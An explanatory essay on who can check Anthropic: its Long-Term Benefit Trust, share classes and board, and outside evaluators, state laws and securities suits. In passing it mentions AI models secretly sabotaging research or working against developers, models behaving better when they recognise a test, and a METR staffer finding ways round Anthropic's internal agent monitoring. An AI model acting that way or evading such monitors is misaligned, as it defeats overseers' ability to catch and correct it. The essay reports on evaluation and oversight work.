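Until a stricter law passes, anyone who wants to stop Anthropic's executives from doing something dangerous will mostly have to do it from inside the company. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for this purpose. When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The strength of that check depends on what the trustees can do and who can take their powers away.

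### How the trust works

The trust has room for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its power reaches the company in three steps:

1. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They have to notify a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.
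2. The trust owns a single Class T share. It carries no right to profits, but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.
3. The directors supervise the executives and can replace them.

The trustees have no direct say over products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's share-offering filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can give advice, and Anthropic must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board must also consult them before it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy, so they had a chance to object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Either they agreed or their objections failed.

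*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, a former trustee who did, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

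The trustees may have to judge a technical dispute. If Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was secretly sabotaging their work, a trustee who used to be a central banker would have to rely on other people's explanations. The trustees can hire or consult experts, but they first have to recognize when they need help.

### The directors the trust has elected

In October 2026, the three directors in trust-elected seats were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the fourth such seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi.

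While the seat was empty, the board had only six directors, so the three elected by the trust could not outvote the other three. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split evenly over one of Dario Amodei's decisions, he could normally have settled the matter himself, unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic accurately describes the trust as electing a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, but this does not guarantee a majority of the sitting directors. The trustees could have secured a majority by filling the seat.

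Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trustees would again be left with three of the seven directors.

Even with a full set of four trust-elected directors, the trustees could not order them to vote a certain way, because directors owe their duties to the company. The trustees can only persuade or replace them. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which gives trust-elected directors a place to raise objections. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found the filing unclear about who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

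### The 2024 argument that the trust may be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, questioned the trust's power in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), when much less about the trust was public. Anthropic had disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not revealed how large it had to be. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. Investors might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it might avoid upsetting them.

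*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented the supermajority rule as a "failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees. It said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company learned from experience, and it called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

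Stein-Perlman then argued that Anthropic had probably kept the percentages private because they looked bad, since publishing them would have little downside for the company. One reader suggested instead that the trust might be so strong that Anthropic did not want investors to start worrying about it, especially after the turmoil at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence, which a company trying to hide the trust's strength would be unlikely to do.

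Another reader thought "powerless" was a great exaggeration, since a body can have real powers that others sometimes override. This reader would have called the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. A third participant put the chance that the trust was powerless at probably more than 10%. They disagreed partly about what "powerless" means. A trust that can elect good directors in ordinary times is useful in many ways, but it doesn't address the main worry of Anthropic's critics if it loses its powers the first time it blocks something profitable.

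Anthropic has since answered several of Stein-Perlman's questions. The names of the trustees and directors are public, and the trust has elected directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the company attached the trust agreement to its filing on 26 October 2026, more than two years after Stein-Perlman asked for it. Stein-Perlman also has less reason to worry about Amazon and Google now. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one.

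### Who holds the votes

The new structure divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
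| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, however much stock Anthropic sells, so they win whenever they agree among themselves. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote". The founders needed the Class F share because their own stakes are small. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

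If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms from then on, so a hostile investor could not replace all the ordinary directors at once. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should eventually become more powerful than it is now, though the most dangerous decisions may come while the founders are still in charge.

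The founders and the trust have separate votes. As long as both use their powers fully, the trust elects four directors, while the founders elect three and also hold the general vote. The founders' "50.1%" therefore doesn't let them choose the whole board, nor does the trust control the company by electing a majority of directors.

### Changing or dissolving the trust

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes two routes that existed after November 2024 under the trust's older rules. One required 85% of stockholders' votes, and the other involved 75% of the founders' voting stock. Both predate the Class F share and its 50.1%, so the 85% and the 50.1% are not parts of a single current rule.

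A hypothetical vote still shows what the founders' share could do. Suppose that dissolving the trust required 85% of the general vote:

- All the Class A shareholders together would have 49.9%, so they could not dissolve the trust without the founders.
- The founders could block any attempt, since anyone with more than 15% could do so.
- The founders could not dissolve the trust with the Class F share alone. They would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They would have a head start because they own Class A shares too, roughly 240 million each.
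- If the founders were deadlocked, their share would copy the Class A split. The trust would then fall if 85% of the Class A votes went against it.

Under this rule, the trust would be safe from investors as long as the founders supported it, but much less safe from the founders.

The actual arrangement seems to share that weakness. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stein-Perlman was therefore right to suspect that somebody could override the trustees, although he was mainly worried about outside investors. Leaving the decision to founders and staff is an improvement for a company whose investors might demand recklessness. But the trust is also meant to check the founders, and it can do so only partly if they can remove it with their employees' help.

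Employees could still vote to protect the trust. Many joined because they worry about AI, and the founders would have to win them over publicly. However, staff also own valuable stock and depend on the founders for their jobs. According to Rijo, they lose their voting shares if they go to work for a competitor, even if they leave in protest. Rijo also reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements.

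The founders also have some influence over the choice of trustees. They helped select the first ones, and Frazier called relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, also sits on the committee that must receive advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a committee that oversees nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

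### What directors owe the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law does not specify which should come first. A board could delay a profitable model for safety reasons, or release it because the revenue would fund safety research, and defend either decision as a reasonable balance.

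Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might have other legal claims, but could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. This was one reason Anthropic created the trust.

The share offering made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. In a private company, the people suing must own at least 2% of the stock. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would have been worth $30 billion. A wealthy critic or a small fund could afford $2 million, which bought about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

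A shareholder who sued would still find it hard to win. Delaware courts generally accept the balance directors choose between profit and public benefit if the directors were adequately informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Because the duty is to balance the two, a shareholder could equally complain that the directors had cared too little about profit. Public benefit status therefore allows a board to be cautious but does little to force it to be.

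Anthropic also publishes an annual account of how well it serves its purpose. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company sets the goals and assesses its own progress, though the trust contributes a closing commentary. Checks by outside evaluators are separate from this report, and how useful the trustees are will depend partly on whether they get such information from people who do not report to management.

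### What happened to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's directors had more direct power in November 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. They controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could fire Sam Altman without investors' approval. They did so on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days later, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were due to leave the board.

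Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown of trust and not safety concerns, though people often tell the episode as a story about safety. It is still relevant to Anthropic because the directors had the legal right to act but could not enforce their decision. The staff and a rich business partner could take the company's value elsewhere.

Stein-Perlman's readers disagreed about whether this made OpenAI's board powerless. One argued that the firing might have worked in slightly different circumstances, since for much of that week prediction markets gave less than even odds that Altman would soon return. Another replied that the traders may not have known how strong Altman's position was. The reply is right about the markets, because the traders' uncertainty does not show that another outcome was possible. The first reader may still be right that the firing could have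 worked, since directors who had prepared the staff and explained the firing more fully would have had a better chance.

To stop Anthropic from using a dangerous model in its own research, the company's trustees would first have to learn about the danger. They would then need four directors willing to outvote the other three, and possibly to dismiss a founder. Next they would face the other founders, who control the general vote, and a staff whose votes could help remove the trust's powers. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, but Anthropic's have a formal way to help do so, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly. The trustees' best hope would be that employees who joined Anthropic for safety reasons would side with them.

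In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the foundation's safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over individual releases.

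That makes OpenAI's arrangement formally stronger, and a state official helped set its terms. But many of the same people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, said of them that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote, which should help a little. Under OpenAI's internal rules, though, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release.

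### Fried's objection to guardians

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects to giving a company's mission to guardians who do not bear the consequences of their decisions. His main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling pension fund investments worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and were hard to remove. He called it "an ill-considered arrangement" and had assumed nobody would copy it, until OpenAI did.

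Anthropic's trustees fit his description fairly well. They own no stock, they choose their successors, and they would lose no money if they ruined the company. Even well-meaning trustees can make mistakes, and those who meet only occasionally may know less about AI than the executives they overrule.

But harm to shareholders is a poor test of the trust, because the trust exists to put something else ahead of them. If the trustees blocked a model that might cause a catastrophe, investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and the trustees would still have done their job. Giving the trustees shares would make them more careful with the company's money, but also less willing to block something profitable. Fried's argument is more convincing as a warning about people who answer to nobody. It also gives founders and investors a reason to keep an override, which is how the trust came to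 be subject to one.

### Protection from investors and accountability to the public

The case for Anthropic's structure is that ordinary shareholders would probably push the company to move faster. They can sell their shares when growth slows, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own none. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can turn down a profitable release without fearing that investors will replace them. Amodei might not have risked Anthropic's government business over surveillance and weapons if a majority of shareholders could have dismissed him for it.

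This protection works only if the people it protects want to be careful, because the votes that let a founder refuse investors' demands also let him ignore their warnings. Founder control is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way, and few people think this has made Meta especially cautious.

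Anthropic's structure does not protect it from its suppliers, which have few votes but could apply pressure through detailed contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of chip rent, and the interest on them rises from 9% to 13% during a breach of the agreement. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September. He cautions that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Anthropic could also afford to slow down for a while, since it had about $131 billion before the offering and expected to keep another $117 billion from the sale of shares. A long pause would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic would still have to pay its bills while its models fell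 behind.

The public has even less power than the shareholders. Neither citizens nor governments choose the trustees, and people who might die in an AI catastrophe cannot remove them for failing to prevent it. A defender could correctly reply that few companies give the public a vote and that Anthropic has accepted more limits on itself than most, but few companies say their product might kill everyone. Public officials could be given one of the trust's seats, or the right to see what the trustees see, without returning power to investors. Anthropic has good reason to be wary of officials after its fights with the Trump administration, and a government seat could become another way to punish the company. A legal duty for the trustees to publish their objections would avoid that danger and let outsiders judge whether the trustees ever say no to the founders.

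## Who can check a lab's safety claims from outside

Anthropic's trustees need information that does not come from management, and so does everyone else who wants to know whether its safety claims are true. An outside check needs four things, and a restaurant inspection shows why each one matters:

- **Access to the evidence.** The inspector can walk into the kitchen and open the fridges.
- **Independence from the company.** The restaurant neither employs the inspector nor chooses who comes.
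- **Freedom to publish.** Customers can read the result, however bad it is.
- **Power to make something happen.** The inspector can fine the owner or close the kitchen.

A check that lacks one of these may still be useful. A restaurant inspector who could only publish grades would still put some people off eating at dirty restaurants, but would be guessing at the grades without seeing the kitchens.

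### METR's review of the August risk report

The most thorough outside check on Anthropic so far is METR's work on its Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of part of the company's argument. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't an outside check, because Anthropic developed Claude.

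In November, METR reviewed the section on automated research, after reading a private version of the report and seeing extensive other unpublished data. It accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it disputed Anthropic's position that those models had not reached the company's early warning threshold for faster AI progress. METR thought they might plausibly have crossed it.

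The dispute was about how Anthropic described its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Its public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, Brinsa reports. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

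METR was right about the wording. Nobody can measure how much research has sped up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a reader of the public version would have assumed a larger safety margin than the evidence supported. Anthropic can reply that it sincerely believed the true figure was lower. But the public needed to know that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold, and learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

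In May, METR (2026) had found worse problems with the previous report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too crude to say much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

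Anthropic planned to revise the public report after this review, so the criticism had some effect. But the company had released Opus 4.6 before METR finished, and METR could not have delayed the release even if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

### The redacted evidence

METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research on the same day as its November review. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers that a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

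Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision on X. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder for outsiders to verify. But he said Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping the details private, and that rivals could learn from those details how to speed up. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

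Anthropic's reason is serious. If METR had published which changes to training produced the largest gains, every competitor could have copied them, and the people most worried about acceleration could reasonably have complained. But the same argument can justify hiding almost anything important about AI research, because the best evidence that a method speeds up progress is often useful to someone who wants to go faster. The public would then learn the least about the most dangerous research. McCandlish is also a poor judge of what to withhold, since he is one of the two executives who decide whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough.

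Showing the evidence privately to an official body would avoid most of this problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and the company refused on 4 December. In a letter sent the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

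Byrne's distinction answers most of Anthropic's stated objection. The risk of a leak remains, since every additional reader is another target for thieves. Attackers target even specialists such as METR, whose *Updates* disclose that in 2026 someone stole a key it used to access public models, and that attackers later probed its systems, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few committee members or their advisers read the document on its premises.

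### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a paper by the AI testing company Apollo Research, gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. A model's safety also depends on the procedures around it, such as whether the company monitors everything the model does. Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

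METR's past work supports the second reason. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that tests of the model alone would not have revealed.

By contrast, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

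Anthropic has since offered more access, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so the next best option is to let experts see it and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace in its offices, but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

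The terms on which METR can publish have also improved. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. By November, Anthropic could still redact evidence, but METR had an explicit right to say when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

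Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) calls the comparison badly misleading and argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR's staff would often fail the test applied to accountants, who would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people being audited.

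These ties are a weakness, though they don't seem to have silenced METR, whose reviews in May and November both publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic does not pay METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could lose the company's goodwill and still have funding. But friendship could still affect a judgement without anyone noticing, especially when the reader can't see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help because a second team with no friends at Anthropic could run them and compare the results.

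Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, who works for an agency that can punish the bank. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR, could decline its individual requests for information and could end the arrangement. METR said the access it got for the acceleration assessment exceeded its expectations, but it did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

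OpenAI's version gives evaluators less than Anthropic's. Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Each organisation has a limited task. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, while Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

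Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and no record survived, Apollo Research could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumours as fact, but it can also let the company keep a true and damaging account private.

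Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, raises a different question about independence. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though it is unusual for a company to make such an offer to its auditor.

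### The AI Safety Index

An organisation that relies on public information does not need a company's permission to publish. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index works this way. A panel of outside experts grades the leading developers in areas such as safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable AI. The institute also sends the companies a questionnaire. For the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked them to describe their current practices, warned them not to include anything confidential and said it would publish the answers in full.

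Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that edition, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies got a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. Anthropic can fairly say that it did at least as well as any competitor, but a C+ is not much of an endorsement of its safety.

Like the scores for the White House promises, the grades partly reflect how open a company is, so a company may get a higher grade by describing mediocre work in detail. The panel cannot inspect unreleased models or check most of the answers. But anyone can check the panel's reasoning, because the panel used public evidence.

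The institute has possible conflicts of interest in both directions. It campaigns for limits on AI and publicly condemned Anthropic in November 2026, so one might expect it to rate the company harshly. But Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led Anthropic's first big investment round. The institute's opposition to what Anthropic does makes the high ranking more credible, though Tallinn's investment is a reason to want a second opinion.

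### What state laws require

State governments, unlike evaluators and campaigners, can punish a company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

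SB 53 also comes close to banning safety-washing. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely believed its false claim would be exempt only if the belief was also reasonable. This standard is sensible, but the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company to apply it. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

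New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic would take in within roughly eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue. The fine would deter it very little, but it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken a safety law.

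Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028 and could give auditors a legal right to the kind of access that METR has had only by invitation. Their value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, because a company that can choose its own has reason to pick a lenient one. 2028 is also a long way off at the current pace of AI development, and Congress might override the law before the first audit.

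### Whether investors can enforce safety claims

Anthropic's share offering brought its statements under federal securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements made elsewhere, such as in a safety report or an interview, but it requires proof that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

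The more specific a claim is, the easier it is to enforce. A court would probably treat "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" as ordinary boasting that no sensible investor would rely on. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is different because someone could compare it with the company's internal figures. Investors might well care about it, since faster research means better products. If Anthropic published a similar statement now while privately estimating that the factor had plausibly passed 2, a shareholder would at least have something specific to dispute.

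Securities law also covers forecasts. American law protects many honest predictions by listed companies, but not those made in an initial public offering, though clear warnings beside a prediction still help in court there. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to tell investors in November that it expected to reach its threshold for automated research.

But these laws compensate people for losing money. Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price of $83. If a misleading safety claim keeps the price up, buyers in the offering have nothing to recover. The people who might suffer most from a dangerous model may own no shares. The law also rewards companies for listing every conceivable danger, whether or not they do anything about it. A filing that says AI might escape human control protects Anthropic from investors who later complain that nobody warned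 them.

State officials can also sue, some more easily than private investors. New York's attorney general, for example, can pursue securities fraud under the state's Martin Act without proving intent, and can demand internal documents before suing. Securities cases could therefore uncover evidence about a lab's safety claims as well as recover money, but only when those claims matter to investors.

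### Disclosure and accountability

Anthropic's defenders can point to how much it publishes voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei listed its long reports among the decisions that had hurt the company commercially, and told Nathan Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of its size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but after reading the August one he admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He thought the mistakes it described were no worse than he would have expected, but he had not expected the company to admit them all.

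Anthropic may not always disclose more than its rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers. METR said that none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In November OpenAI released data on how well its models had predicted text over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Such data are relevant to how fast a company is improving its models, and Anthropic had just redacted most of METR's best evidence on that subject.

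Critics answer that a company that chooses what to disclose is not accountable, however much it discloses, because it can pick the subject and the wording and can stop disclosing. The table applies the four requirements to the main checks on frontier companies.

| Check | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Extensive, but by invitation | Unpaid, with some social ties | Its conclusions, but not all the evidence | None |
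| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and records for four months | Separate organisation chosen by OpenAI | Its conclusions, with limits on evidence and staff accounts | None |
| AI Safety Index | Public information and questionnaires | Run by campaigners, with a link to an investor | Full | Bad publicity |
| California under SB 53 | Published documents, incident reports and confidential summaries | Elected officials | Limited by confidentiality | Fines |
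| Shareholder lawsuits | Internal documents, if the case gets far enough | Investors seeking money | Mostly public court records | Damages |

The evaluators who know most about the models have no power over the companies, and the officials who can punish a company see mainly what it sends them. The critics are therefore right that disclosure has not made Anthropic accountable. But disclosure has made the company easier to criticise. Anthropic let METR read the private version of the August report, and without that access METR could not have shown that the public version understated the acceleration. A company that published nothing and gave outsiders no access would have avoided that embarrassment, so critics who want more openness should avoid criticising only the labs that offer it.

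Mowshowitz also put a condition on his praise, saying he thought better of Anthropic "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access makes a large omission harder to hide, but METR can find only what is in the material it sees. A law could remove the need for that presumption only if it let an inspector demand records that Anthropic had not offered and made it an offence to withhold them.

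## Whether the AI safety field can criticise the labs freely

Social ties like METR's to people at Anthropic are common in AI safety. The field is small, and many of those who know enough to judge a lab have worked at one, have friends there or have taken grants from its investors. Some critics think these ties make people hold back criticism. If so, experts' public verdicts on the labs are milder than their private ones. Showing that the ties change what anyone says is much harder than showing that they exist.

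### Money and careers

Two of the field's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune at Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

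| Date | Link between the field and the labs |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board. He shares a house with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and is engaged to Daniela Amodei |
| May 2021 | Tallinn leads Anthropic's first big investment round, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz takes part |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business puts $500 million into non-voting Anthropic shares |
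| January 2025 | Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, joins Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith leaves Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic goes public with a plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund |

Bankman-Fried no longer has any influence over the field. He is serving 25 years for fraud, and the administrators of his bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024. Many AI safety researchers belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and he had been one of its leading donors. The head of one charity told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

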